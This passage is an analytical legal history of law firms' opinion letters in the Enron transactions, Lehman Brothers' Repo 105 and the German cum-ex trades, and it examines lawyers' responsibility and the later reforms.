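Andrews and Kurth worked on 28 SFAS 140 transfers between November 1998 and October 2001 and delivered at least 24 opinions on them. In 15 of the 28, Enron repaid the money early and took the asset back. If Enron had planned this from the start, it is doubtful that the company ever gave up control of the assets.

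The firm's lawyers saw the difficulty and asked Enron in December 1999 whether it mattered if Enron already intended to find another buyer and repay within two months. Batson found no evidence that anyone answered. The firm apparently thought this was a question for accountants, but Batson considered it a legal one.

By May 2001, an Enron employee, Bill Bowes, had sent Andrews and Kurth a memo explaining that early repayment was always the planned way out of these deals. He wrote that the deal documents did not mention the plan and could not do so "for financial accounting and legal opinion purposes". Bowes asked whether his description was accurate, and a lawyer at the firm replied with comments. Because the documents left out Enron's intention to repay early, an opinion based on them was as unreliable as one based on the false statements of intention that KPMG's clients had signed.

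### Tax letters for a company with no tax to save

Enron bought tax opinions too, although it reported tax losses of nearly $5 billion for 1996 to 2000 and had no current tax bill to reduce. Cook (2003), who led the team that examined 11 of Enron's tax deals for Batson, told senators in *Written Testimony of Philip C. Cook* that the purpose was to raise reported profit. Accounting rules let a company record the value of a future tax deduction immediately if the deduction will probably survive a challenge, which lowers the tax expense in the company's accounts.

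In a deal called Teresa, Enron moved its Houston office building into a partnership, which leased it back to Enron. The partnership was eventually supposed to return the building with a tax basis more than $1 billion higher, which would give Enron larger deductions. Between 1997 and 2001, the deal cost Enron about $131 million in extra tax but added $229 million to its reported net income by letting it report future tax savings that it might never receive. All 11 deals together added $886.5 million to net income by September 2001.

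The accounting rules required the tax position to be "probable", and a "more likely than not" letter was too weak to meet that standard. Enron and Andersen therefore generally relied on "should" letters, which Cook said meant a 70% to 90% chance of success. Batson was sceptical that Enron should have won. The bankruptcy prevented most of the planned deductions, so the IRS will never test most of these opinions.

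Enron repeatedly used a few law firms for the opinion letters, and paid as much as $1 million for a single deal. Some of the firms had already worked for the investment bank that was selling the structure. Others advised Enron on one deal and the bank on the next. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2003) found the same pattern in its own investigation of Enron, and its report referred to the "same small pool of outside advisers", as quoted in The Lawyer's *Congress slams Enron advisers over tax*. The article names Vinson and Elkins among Enron's advisers, along with King & Spalding and Shearman & Sterling, the two firms whose letters failed to protect Long Term. Shearman & Sterling received $1.1 million for one Enron deal, Project Apache, according to The Lawyer's *Firms sweat it out as Joint Committee slams Enronitis*.

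Clients may return to the same lawyers simply because few others understand such complicated structures. But a firm that has helped a bank sell a structure can hardly tell the next buyer that it doesn't work. Andersen was in the same position. Banks hired it to write a letter on the accounting for a hypothetical deal, and it then advised Enron on the accounting for the real one.

### The Watkins review

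In August 2001 an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She wrote anonymously at first, then met Lay for about an hour. One of her main concerns was the Raptors, a group of entities that supposedly protected Enron against losses on its investments. Wincenty Kaminski, Enron's head of research, later compared the arrangement to buying home insurance from your wife. The Raptors' assets were largely Enron's own shares, so the protection would fail if those shares also fell.

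Watkins proposed that Enron hire independent lawyers and auditors, but Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, turned to Vinson and Elkins, which had worked on the Raptors and where he had practised for 20 years. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), Derrick said that the firm already knew the transactions and could start quickly. This was true, and the outsiders Enron hired that October took several months to report. But Vinson and Elkins knew the deals because it had helped carry them out, which gave it a reason not to find fault with them.

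The firm and Derrick agreed on the limits of its review in advance. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduces the firm's letter of 15 October 2001, which sets them out. The firm would consider only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation. It would not second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every transaction in detail or carry out a full-scale inquiry. Its lawyers formally interviewed nine Enron employees, including Watkins and Fastow, and two Andersen partners, but did not approach former employees or LJM's investors.

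Watkins had alleged a handshake deal under which Fastow's LJM funds would never lose money on business with Enron. Fastow denied it, and Watkins admitted she had heard of the deal only as a rumour. The letter called the accounting "creative and aggressive" but reported that nobody interviewed had reason to think it technically wrong. It concluded that the facts did not justify a wider investigation.

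A short section of the letter, headed "Potential Bad Cosmetics", warns that outsiders could argue that the Raptor deals involved no true third party and that the Raptors might be unable to pay what they owed Enron. These were among the main defects in the deals, but the firm treated them as a risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. The day after the letter, Enron announced $1.01 billion of charges, more than half of which came from closing the Raptors. It filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later.

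One member of the House committee asked how anyone could assess an accounting complaint without examining the accounting. The subcommittee's chairman, James Greenwood, wondered why a later inquiry for Enron's board had found things that Vinson and Elkins had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight*. The firm replied that the appropriate senior officers already knew about Watkins's main concerns and had addressed them, which offered little reassurance because her complaint was about senior officers.

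Max Hendrick, the partner who signed the letter, defended the review at the 2006 trial of Lay and Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints* reported Hendrick's testimony that office gossip and footnotes in financial reports had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns. He may well have been right about her sources, but a broader investigation could have tested the rumours by questioning LJM's investors or examining its records.

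### What Batson found and did not find

Batson had about 100 colleagues, some 300 witnesses and more than 40 million pages of evidence. He looked for "sufficient evidence" from which a jury could find against a lawyer, but did not decide whether any lawyer was liable. Sufficient evidence is the test for whether a claim should go to trial, and a claim can pass it even when there is good evidence on the other side.

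He considered two kinds of claim. For malpractice, Enron would have to prove that a lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably prudent lawyer and that this harmed Enron. For aiding and abetting, it would have to prove that the lawyer knew of an officer's wrongdoing, rather than only suspecting it, and gave substantial help.

Batson found sufficient evidence for both kinds of claim against both firms. He also criticised Vinson and Elkins for its work on Project Nahanni, in which Enron borrowed Treasury securities shortly before the end of 1999, sold them, and reported the proceeds as cash from operations. The terms ensured repayment within a month of closing. He criticised the firm's advice on Enron's 2001 proxy statement, a document for shareholders that left out how much Fastow was making from LJM. The firm did not know the amount, but it knew that Fastow wanted to keep it from the board.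 Batson also faulted the firm's handling of the Watkins review because it did not fully disclose its part in the deals or its own earlier worries about them, some of which resembled hers.

Enron had more than 250 in-house lawyers, and they did no better. In August 2000 one of them, Stuart Zisman, warned senior colleagues that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad ones and that people might think Enron was "cooking" its books. Nobody passed his warning on to the board. Another, Kristina Mordaunt, invested $5,826 in a partnership called Southampton without the approval that Enron's code of ethics required, and got back more than $1 million.

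Batson suggested that some lawyers had come to see Enron's officers as their clients, although their duty was to the company. Others thought their job was to carry out decisions and not to question them.

### The firms' defence

John Villa, who represented Vinson and Elkins, told the ABA Journal that Batson had set aside contrary evidence and had not concluded that the firm committed malpractice. Andrews and Kurth's lawyer called the criticisms unfounded. Both firms denied knowing of any wrongdoing by Enron's officers.

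A fuller defence of the lawyers runs as follows. Accounting was Andersen's responsibility, and Andersen had approved the treatment of the deals. Whether to do a deal was a business decision, and Enron's board had approved many of them. Texas rules ordinarily require a lawyer to follow the client's decisions, and lawyers generally owe their duties to the client, not the public. Each opinion letter also stated what it covered, and a true issuance opinion was not presented as anything more.

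The board often lacked the facts, which weakens the point about business decisions. For example, it did not know that two more Enron employees were helping Fastow manage LJM2, although some of the company's own lawyers knew.

The lawyers could reasonably rely on Andersen for pure accounting questions, but Andersen was also relying on them. Robert Rasmussen, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the ABA Journal that lawyers and accountants each assume the other group has approved a deal. The legal and accounting questions in a true sale overlap so much that each profession could cite the other's approval without either having checked the whole transaction.

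The firms' best argument is the wording of their letters. A lawyer may usually answer a narrow question and leave the reader to judge whether it was the right question. The argument fails if, as Batson thought a jury could find, Vinson and Elkins knew that Andersen was relying on its letters for a conclusion they did not contain.

In any claim by Enron itself, a court could also have attributed its officers' wrongdoing to the company and reduced its damages or dismissed the claim. Enron's shareholders sued Vinson and Elkins separately in April 2002, alleging that the firm had helped to inflate Enron's results. The firm denied this.

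### The Sarbanes-Oxley rule

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, largely in response to Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 307 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it. The resulting rule took effect in August 2003.

Texas's Rule 1.12 already required a lawyer to take reasonable steps if the lawyer knew that an officer was breaking the law or violating a duty to the company in a way likely to cause it substantial injury. Those steps could include going to the board, but the lawyer had some discretion. The SEC rule sets a lower threshold and leaves less discretion. A lawyer who has credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must normally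 go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

The rule lets a lawyer report to the SEC in some circumstances but does not require it. The SEC also proposed making lawyers withdraw and notify it when a company failed to act, but never adopted the proposal. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so shareholders cannot sue a lawyer for breaking it.

Under this rule, Zisman's warning about the Raptors might have reached Enron's board a year before Watkins wrote to Lay. The rule would probably have made less difference to the opinion letters, because a lawyer who believes that the auditor has approved the accounting may see no evidence of a violation to report. A company can also respond appropriately if, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee, it has a lawyer review the evidence and the lawyer advises that it has a colorable defence, meaning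 one that a lawyer could properly argue. Enron's directors would have had to agree to the Vinson and Elkins review beforehand, instead of hearing a summary afterwards.

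## Linklaters, Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, used an opinion letter from the London law firm Linklaters to report tens of billions of dollars of short-term borrowing as sales. Like Enron, Lehman needed a legal opinion for its accounts. Vinson and Elkins sometimes gave Enron's auditor an opinion on the wrong question, but Linklaters probably answered its question correctly, and the harm came from how Lehman used the answer.

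### From a loan to a sale

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back on a set date for the same amount plus interest. The securities are worth slightly more than the cash, and the difference is called the "haircut". Lehman's haircut on government bonds was typically about 2%. The contract describes a sale and a repurchase, but the bank has in effect borrowed money and normally records a debt.

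From 2001 Lehman also used a variant called Repo 105, handing over at least $105 of bonds for $100 of cash. A version for shares, Repo 108, required $108. Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, treated the two together. Lehman recorded a sale and no debt, even though it still received the interest on the bonds and had to take them back, usually after seven to ten days. It used the same contract as for its ordinary repos and mostly the same counterparties.

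This depended on the larger haircut. Under the accounting standard SFAS 140, a seller still controlled securities if it had to buy back the same or nearly the same ones and held enough cash to pay substantially all of the cost of replacing them. A bank that receives $98 for $100 of bonds can replace nearly all of them if the buyer fails to return them. Lehman received $100 for $105 of bonds, or about 95% of their value, and reasoned that this was too little to meet that test. The standard gave 98% as a typical case of retained control but set no exact cut-off.

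So Lehman improved its accounts by accepting worse terms. John Feraca, who ran the desk that carried out the trades, told Valukas that counterparties did not usually ask for the larger haircut.

### What it did to the accounts

Valukas illustrated the effect with a simplified bank that has $27 billion of shareholders' equity. Gross leverage is total assets divided by equity. Net leverage, in this example, subtracts $350 billion of lending backed by securities from total assets before dividing.

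| Step | Total assets | Gross leverage | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| Raise $50 billion through ordinary repos | $850 billion | 31 | 19 |
| Use that cash to pay other debts | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| Instead, raise $50 billion through Repo 105 | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| Use that cash to pay other debts | $750 billion | 28 | 15 |

Repo 105 let Lehman remove $50 billion of bonds from its accounts and use the cash it received to pay off $50 billion of debt, whereas an ordinary repo would only have replaced one debt with another. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman would borrow again, repay the cash and take the bonds back.

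The next table gives the amounts outstanding at the end of three quarters, together with the part that used securities from Lehman's American companies.

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 | American part | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | $14.9 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
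| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | $13.6 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

According to a 2007 audit document, Lehman's threshold for reopening a closed balance sheet was a change of 0.1 in net leverage. Repo 105 changed net leverage by 17 to 19 times that amount.

Lehman had a strong motive to use Repo 105 from mid-2007, when investors and rating agencies wanted investment banks to reduce their leverage but Lehman could not sell many of its property loans without large losses. Its use of Repo 105 had generally stayed at or below about $25 billion until then, and it roughly doubled within a year. In an April 2008 email, Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, called it "another drug we r on".

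Valukas found no business purpose for Repo 105 beyond its effect on Lehman's accounts. Lehman could have borrowed the same money more cheaply through ordinary repos, and its use of Repo 105 fell sharply soon after each quarter ended. By 20 March 2008, less than three weeks after the February quarter-end, one trading business alone had cut its use by $22.4 billion.

Managers had made rules to prevent such swings. Traders were supposed to keep about 80% of the month-end amount outstanding throughout the month, and the month-end amount was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. Lehman did not follow these rules. Ed Grieb, then its global financial controller, said they were meant to ensure that the trades had a legitimate business purpose, but it is hard to see how a quota could do that. Valukas thought the rules were really used to keep the trades from attracting attention.

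### The letter of 31 May 2006

Lehman first obtained an opinion on these transactions in May 2001 and had it updated in 2004 and 2006, according to its July 2006 slides, *Accounting Theory Behind Repo 105 / 108*. Valukas could find only the last version, Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006). This nine-page opinion is much more careful than the letters KPMG and Jenkens sold.

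Linklaters considered whether English law would treat the transfer of securities in a repo as a sale of the seller's entire interest or as a charge. A charge is a lender's security over an asset in which the borrower keeps an interest. The firm limited its opinion to English law and examined only the 1995 and 2000 versions of one standard contract, the Global Master Repurchase Agreement.

The main argument depends on the difference between getting back the same thing and getting back an equivalent. If someone pawns a watch, they can repay the loan and demand that particular watch, so they have kept an interest in it. If someone lends a friend a £20 note, the friend can spend it and return a different one. The lender has a claim for £20 but no longer owns the original note.

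Linklaters found that securities under this contract were like the banknote. The buyer had to return securities of the same series and nominal value, but not necessarily the ones it had received. It could sell the originals in the meantime and did not have to keep them separate from its own assets. The seller therefore kept no ownership interest in them, and the transfer was a sale.

The firm then dealt with features of the contract that might point the other way:

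- **Interest and dividends.** The buyer had to pay the seller an amount equal to any income from the securities. Linklaters saw this as an ordinary debt, because the buyer did not have to hold the income separately for the seller.
- **Votes.** Under an annex on shares, the seller could direct how the buyer voted. But this applied only if the buyer still held the shares, so it did not oblige the buyer to keep them.
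- **Scarce securities.** If the seller could not easily buy replacements, an English court might order the buyer to deliver the securities instead of paying damages. That could give the seller a new ownership interest in them.

Linklaters avoided the last difficulty by assuming that the securities were liquid, meaning that the buyer could easily sell them and buy equivalent ones. This assumption mattered to the legal result, but it was reasonable and Lehman could check it. Most of the securities were government or agency bonds. In a May 2008 test, Lehman found that nearly 95% of the securities had investment-grade ratings, although a good rating does not prove that a bond is liquid. Traders tried to include less liquid assets but could not find willing counterparties.

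The firm also assumed that the contract was not a "sham" and that the parties had made no conflicting side agreement, such as Andrew Fastow's promise to Citigroup in the Enron deal. It warned that whether ownership had passed would depend on the law of the place where the securities were legally located, which for securities held through an account could be the country where the account was kept.

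Subject to those limits, Linklaters concluded that the seller "will have disposed of its entire proprietary interest". This wording was strong enough for US auditors, who could not accept an opinion that said only "should".

The Linklaters opinion did not mention SFAS 140, leverage or the 5% haircut. Its reasoning applied to every repo under the contract, including the ordinary ones, which Lehman continued to book as loans. A legal sale was therefore only one of the conditions for the accounting treatment. In its slides, Lehman addressed each condition separately, using the Linklaters opinion to show that the assets were beyond the seller's reach and the extra haircut to show that Lehman lacked the cash to buy them back.

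The opinion also addressed who owned the bonds, not who would bear a loss on them. If the bonds fell from $105 to $90, Lehman still had to buy them back for $100 plus interest. Under the English analysis, a transfer could be a sale even if the seller kept all the price risk. Vinson and Elkins, by contrast, had at first refused to call Enron's Sundance transfer a true sale because Citigroup bore none of the risk.

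### Who was allowed to use the letter

Linklaters addressed the letter only to Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the bank's London subsidiary. Nobody else could rely on it, and Lehman could not show it to others without Linklaters' consent, except to give a copy to its auditors "for the purpose of preparing the firm's balance sheets". Linklaters therefore knew that the letter might affect how Lehman reported its assets, even though Linklaters gave no opinion on accounting.

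The firm accepted no responsibility to the auditors. This was very close to the "use but not rely" wording that US audit guidance told auditors to refuse. The same paragraph limits the letter to "the issue of the Notes", although the transactions described in the letter involve no issue of notes. The phrase is probably left over from another opinion, so Linklaters may not have thought carefully about how Lehman would use this one.

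An auditor who read the letter could have raised these points. Ernst and Young's American firm audited the group's accounts, and a separate British Ernst and Young firm audited the London subsidiary. The American firm did not review the letter, and William Schlich, its lead partner, did not know whether anyone there had ever seen it. He told Valukas that his team had become comfortable with Lehman's accounting policy, and described the team's review of the policy as purely "theoretical".

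### American bonds and English law

Lehman's accounting policy stated that it generally could not obtain a true sale opinion on repos under US law. Several former employees confirmed this, and Valukas concluded that the bank had been unable to find an American law firm that would give one. He did not name the firms that refused or give their reasons. The Independent's *London link to $50bn Lehman cover-up* reported that Lehman approached Linklaters only after the American search had failed. Valukas did not establish this sequence, and he found no evidence about whether Linklaters had helped develop Repo 105.

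The refusal does not show that Linklaters was wrong. US courts had reached different conclusions about repos. In 1994 the Supreme Court treated them as loans for tax purposes, while in 1998 a federal court in New York treated one as a sale in a bankruptcy dispute. A careful American lawyer might have written that a court "should" find a sale, but not that it "would". An English lawyer could be more confident because the question was about English law.

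Lehman's next step is much harder to defend. It used the English opinion for securities that belonged to its American companies:

1. An American subsidiary passed $105 of bonds to the London subsidiary for $105 in cash, through an internal repo with no haircut.
2. The London subsidiary passed the bonds to an outside bank for $100. Lehman's parent company supplied the missing $5.
3. The American subsidiary used its cash, most likely to pay short-term debts.
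4. About a week later, the companies reversed both transfers.

The Linklaters opinion assumed that the seller, here the London subsidiary, owned the securities when it passed them on. It did not settle the legal effect of the internal repo that had moved them from New York to London. If an American court would have treated that repo as a loan secured on the bonds, the assumption was doubtful. The opinion could then be correct given its assumptions but not apply to the transaction, like the opinion on shares that the owner had actually bought nine months ago.

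Feraca could not recall anyone at Lehman analysing whether the internal repos complied with the bank's own policy. He said middle managers did not care about the difference between English and American law. Grieb knew that Lehman had no American legal opinion and that American securities were going to London solely for Repo 105. When Valukas asked whether this had worried him, Grieb said he had "never linked the issues".

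By April 2008, Lehman was treating the lack of a local legal opinion as a problem it could solve by moving the securities. That month its Australian business also asked about using Repo 105, and Feraca suggested that it could pass securities through London, though he added that this was "not ideal". Marie Stewart, the global head of accounting policy, refused to approve it even if it technically worked.

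Some of Lehman's rivals may once have done similar trades. The 2006 slides list Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns as users and Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan as non-users, though Valukas did not check this. By late 2007 Lehman's staff believed it was the only large investment bank still doing them.

### Disclosure and the case for Linklaters

Valukas mainly faulted Lehman for not disclosing Repo 105 while telling investors that it treated repos as borrowing. He did not decide whether the accounting complied with SFAS 140, because a company can follow individual accounting rules and still mislead its investors. If Lehman had disclosed the amounts and its duty to buy back the securities, analysts could have added the missing debt themselves.

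Rating agencies and regulators said they would have wanted to know about Repo 105. Lehman's outside directors had not known about it either, but not all of them thought it important. One of them, Henry Kaufman, said that $50 billion of such trades was not significant even if it changed net leverage by about two points. That seems too relaxed, since the bank was presenting its lower leverage to investors as an achievement, but it shows that people could disagree about the size of the problem.

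Linklaters has a good defence on this evidence. It answered a question of English law, stated its assumptions and did not claim to cover American law. The ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, citing Legal Week, noted that there was no suggestion the firm had acted contrary to UK law. The timing also helps the firm, because when it signed the 2006 letter, Repo 105 had just reached a record of about $21 billion, and the large quarter-end increases came more than a year later. Linklaters also had no control over what Lehman told its shareholders.

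But the firm did know that the letter was for a bank's balance sheet. A lawyer in that position could have asked what accounting treatment Lehman wanted, or where the securities would come from. A sentence excluding securities that came from American affiliates would have taken almost no effort to write, and might have made it harder for Grieb to overlook the problem. Valukas's evidence does not show whether Linklaters asked either question. A disinterested lawyer would probably have reached the same conclusion about English law, so any failure by the firm was in not asking about more than English law.

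### Should lawyers answer for how clients use their advice?

Kershaw and Moorhead (2013), two law professors in London, accepted in *Consequential responsibility for client wrongs* that the opinion was legally accurate but called it a "necessary precursor" to Lehman's accounting. They argued that the law already has principles for deciding when someone who helps another do wrong should share responsibility, and that regulators could apply them to transactional lawyers.

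Under their proposal, even a lawyer whose advice was accurate would be responsible if there was a "real, substantial and foreseeable risk" that the client would use it to act unlawfully, or probably unlawfully. Legal Futures' *SRA needs to hold "overzealous lawyers" to account* reports that they wanted the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, to write this into specific conduct rules.

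According to Dan Bindman, an editor at Legal Futures, the authors argued that the idea of zealously pursuing a client's interests grew out of the need to protect individuals from the state. They thought it fits less well when a large company wants advice on how to satisfy a regulatory standard, and that the high fees for such work encourage lawyers to find clever ways around the rules. Bindman also noted that they did not use the case to assign blame.

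Kershaw and Moorhead preferred a specific rule because broad principles leave the decision to lawyers who have strong financial reasons to help the client. They admitted that a specific rule would be just as ineffective as the existing principles if nobody enforced it, but thought it would give lawyers a clearer standard and the regulator a starting point.

At a seminar on the article, some participants doubted that anyone could draft such a rule without making lawyers too cautious. This objection is serious because the Linklaters opinion dealt with a standard contract that banks use for ordinary, lawful borrowing. If the firm were held responsible for every later misuse, it would need to investigate each client's accounting before explaining what the contract meant.

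Participants also suggested that clients would behave unlawfully anyway. That argument is less convincing in Lehman's case, because the bank's own policy required a true sale opinion and it could not get one in the United States. Without Linklaters' opinion, Lehman would have had to find another English firm, change its policy or give up the trades.

It is unclear whether Linklaters would have failed the proposed test. In 2006 it could easily foresee that Lehman would record repos as sales, but SFAS 140 may have allowed this. The serious wrong Valukas identified, hiding the trades from investors, was harder to foresee. The updates in 2004 and 2006 would have been natural times to ask more. Lehman had by then used the earlier opinions for several years, so Linklaters could have asked for what purpose, without guessing about the future.

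### What happened afterwards

Valukas reported in March 2010 that he had found enough evidence to support claims against Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three successive finance chiefs, Chris O'Meara, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt. He also found enough to support a malpractice claim against Ernst and Young. Like Batson's findings on Enron, these did not establish that anyone was liable. Valukas identified no claim against Linklaters in his conclusions on Repo 105.

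The case against Ernst and Young depended partly on a warning from inside Lehman. Matthew Lee, a senior finance employee, had complained to management about the bank's balance sheet in May 2008. On 12 June he told Schlich and another Ernst and Young auditor, Hillary Hansen, that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. Hansen wrote this down. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day but did not tell it what Lee had said, although its chairman had asked for an investigation of every allegation Lee made. On 10 July the firm signed its review of Lehman's quarterly accounts.

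Schlich did not recall Lee mentioning Repo 105. He also told Valukas that the audit did not require his team to consider the volume or timing of the trades. But Lehman was using the trades to change its quarter-end leverage, so an auditor who ignored their volume and timing would miss the main reason for them.

Linklaters continued to work on Lehman matters. PricewaterhouseCoopers hired Simon Firth, the partner whose contact details head the 2006 letter, to help sort out the bank's derivatives, according to GlobalCapital's *Linklaters' Firth Drafted In To Scope Lehman Derivative Book*. The High Court's judgment in *Pearson & Ors v Lehman Brothers Finance SA & Ors* (2010), issued eight months after Valukas's report, lists Linklaters as solicitors for the administrators of the London subsidiary, which the firm had earlier advised on its repos.

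The US accounting standard-setter amended parts of SFAS 140 in June 2009, effective for financial years starting after 15 November that year. The amendment came nine months before Valukas published his findings, so it can't have been a response to them. The most direct way to stop Repo 105 would be to remove the cash test and treat any firm commitment to buy back equivalent securities at a fixed price as borrowing. Under that rule, Lehman would have had to record the debt whatever the size of the haircut, and an English true sale opinion would have made no difference.

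## Later European cases: German dividend trades and British avoidance schemes

In January 2024 a Frankfurt court sentenced Ulf Johannemann to prison for writing opinion letters. Johannemann, a former partner and head of global tax at the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, had advised Maple Bank between 2006 and 2009 on "cum-ex" trades, in which two parties each claimed credit for a single payment of tax. In Britain, the government was more worried about barristers whose opinions helped promoters sell avoidance schemes to the public, and in 2026 Parliament made it easier to name them.

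### One tax payment, two refunds

The name comes from the Latin for "with" and "without", because the shares are sold with a dividend and delivered without it. When a German company pays a dividend, it withholds tax, and the shareholder can then set that tax against other tax or get it back. Suppose Anna owns shares worth €10,000, which are about to pay a dividend of €400, and the tax rate is a round 25%:

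1. Just before the dividend date, Ben sells Clara €10,000 of the same shares, with the dividend. He doesn't own any yet, so this is a short sale.
2. The company pays Anna €300 and sends €100 to the tax office. Anna's bank gives her a certificate for the €100.
3. Ben buys Anna's shares, now worth €9,600 without the dividend, and delivers them to Clara.
4. Clara paid for a dividend she didn't receive, so Ben pays her €300 in compensation.
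5. Clara's bank gives her a certificate for €100 of tax too, although nobody withheld any tax on Ben's payment. Anna and Clara both claim €100.

| | Before the claims | Tax claimed back | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −€100 | €100 | €0 |
| Ben | +€100 | none | +€100 |
| Clara | −€100 | €100 | €0 |
| Tax office | +€100 | −€200 | −€100 |

Ben's profit equals the second refund. He can share it with Clara through a side trade at an artificial price, such as an underpriced option.

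### The ownership argument

To claim the credit, a shareholder had to give the tax office an original tax certificate, according to an expert statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The tax office saw Clara's certificate but not the short sale behind it.

The legal argument for the second claim was that Clara became the "beneficial owner" of the shares when she agreed to buy them, before Ben delivered anything. On this view, Anna still owned them too, so the shares briefly had two owners, both entitled to the credit. The argument also held that the legislature had left a gap in the statute, which taxpayers were free to use. Like the *Helmer* argument for COBRA, it drew on real precedents, in this case decisions by Germany's highest tax court on when ownership passes.

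In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, rejected it. As PwC's *Cum-ex trading is tax evasion* explains, the judges held that the earlier decisions did not cover these short sales, because agreeing to such a sale never made the buyer a beneficial owner. They also held that a taxpayer could claim only tax that someone had actually withheld. The second reason is stronger because it would defeat Clara's claim even if she had owned the shares.

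The case had begun in Bonn, where a court ruled in March 2020 that cum-ex trades were criminal. The two defendants received suspended sentences of 22 months and one year. The court also ordered €14 million confiscated from one of them and €176.6 million from a third party, according to the 2021 judgment published in HRRS, a German criminal law journal. The highest tax court also ruled against the trades in February 2022, according to slides from the University of Mannheim (2023).

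### What Freshfields wrote for Maple

London investment banks usually went to Freshfields for advice on cum-ex. Accounting Today's *Ex-Freshfields partner convicted over tax scandal* lists JPMorgan, Merrill Lynch, Barclays, Macquarie and Lehman Brothers among the firm's clients. Maple's bankers later argued in their defence that they would not have done the deals without the firm's advice. Maple's former head of trading testified that the strategy would not have gone ahead if Johannemann had called it fraud, according to a press report on Today in the Markets. He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the bank obtained new letters for each year's trades, which suggests it considered them important.

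Johannemann appealed against his conviction, and in its ruling the BGH (2025), as Germans abbreviate the Federal Court of Justice, compared the assumed facts in his letters with what had happened:

| Opinion letter | What it assumed or left out | What the courts found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | the short seller and Maple did not coordinate their orders or share the profit | they agreed each day's total volume and price in advance, and shared the profit through mispriced options |
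| March 2007 | all trades, including the options, were at market prices, and the two did not share the profit | the option prices were artificial and served to share the profit |
| 2008 and 2009 | the same as in 2007 | the same as in 2007 |
| Revised letters for 2007–2009 | no mention of short sales | the trades depended on short sales |

The 2006 letter was partly true, because the two sides carried out individual trades at different times and prices, but they had fixed the daily totals beforehand. Johannemann revised the later letters after the finance ministry issued guidance in May 2009. Leaving out the short sales made the letters less accurate just as the legal risk became clearer.

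The court also found that Johannemann knew that Maple received only compensation payments, that it issued itself certificates for tax nobody had withheld, and that it would not tell the tax office. He thought it "very likely" that the tax office would refuse the credit if it understood the trades. His letters were therefore most useful to Maple as long as the tax office was unaware of these facts.

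### When a courtesy opinion is a crime

German lawyers call a letter of this kind a *Gefälligkeitsgutachten*, or courtesy opinion, because the lawyer writes it to oblige the client. Heuking's *BGH* (2025), a German law firm's note on the ruling, describes such opinions as neither independent, careful nor complete. The term overlaps with "permissive opinion", but the court did not make every overly helpful letter a crime. It distinguished three things a lawyer might get wrong:

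- **The legal conclusion.** A lawyer may reject even the prevailing view on a disputed question, as long as the alternative is defensible. Competent advice of this kind is not a crime, even if a court later disagrees.
- **The state of the law.** A lawyer who deliberately hides a serious opposing view or good counterarguments may be giving false information.
- **The facts.** A lawyer who knowingly uses false or incomplete facts to reach the wanted result may also be giving false advice, even if the legal reasoning is sound.

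The court upheld Johannemann's conviction on the third ground. That ground largely avoided the best argument for cum-ex lawyers, that the law remained disputed until 2021, as the journal Betriebs-Berater (2025) acknowledges. Johannemann could have been right about beneficial ownership and still have helped Maple evade tax by describing different trades from the ones it carried out. Under this test, a prosecutor does not have to prove that a lawyer disbelieved a legal argument, which is very hard to prove. The Daugerdas jury also seems to have found false dates easier to judge than an optimistic "more likely than not" opinion.

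A courtesy opinion is of little use to the client either. German criminal law excuses someone who made an unavoidable mistake about the law, and a lawyer's advice can support that excuse. But Heuking explains that the client must have given all the relevant facts to a qualified and independent lawyer and checked that the answer was plausible. In another cum-ex case, decided in July 2025, BGH (2025) relied partly on the fact that the adviser behind the opinions openly demanded a share of the profit, so the client had no reason to see him as neutral. Judge Kroupa had reasoned similarly about PwC's fee in *Canal*.

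### The confession and the penalties

Johannemann defended his advice until December 2023. Two weeks after the judges told him to expect a conviction, he confessed that he had "totally failed" as a lawyer. Accounting Today's *Top bank advisor admits turning 'blind eye' in tax scandal* reports that he said he made possible whatever clients wanted by pushing aside his own view of the law and asking no questions. He had learned from senior colleagues to apply the law in a "mathematical" way that ignored common-sense objections. He became a partner only in 2007, after the first of the Maple letters.

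Johannemann's testimony is valuable evidence of how a permissive opinion comes to be written, but he was also pleading for leniency. Judge Werner Gröschel suspected that Johannemann was angry at being caught rather than sorry. Johannemann told the judges that he "didn't want to know the whole truth", but the appeal court concluded that he already knew the important parts.

The judge told him he had broken a principle that even a reasonably talented primary school pupil could learn: "You can't get twice what you only pay for once."

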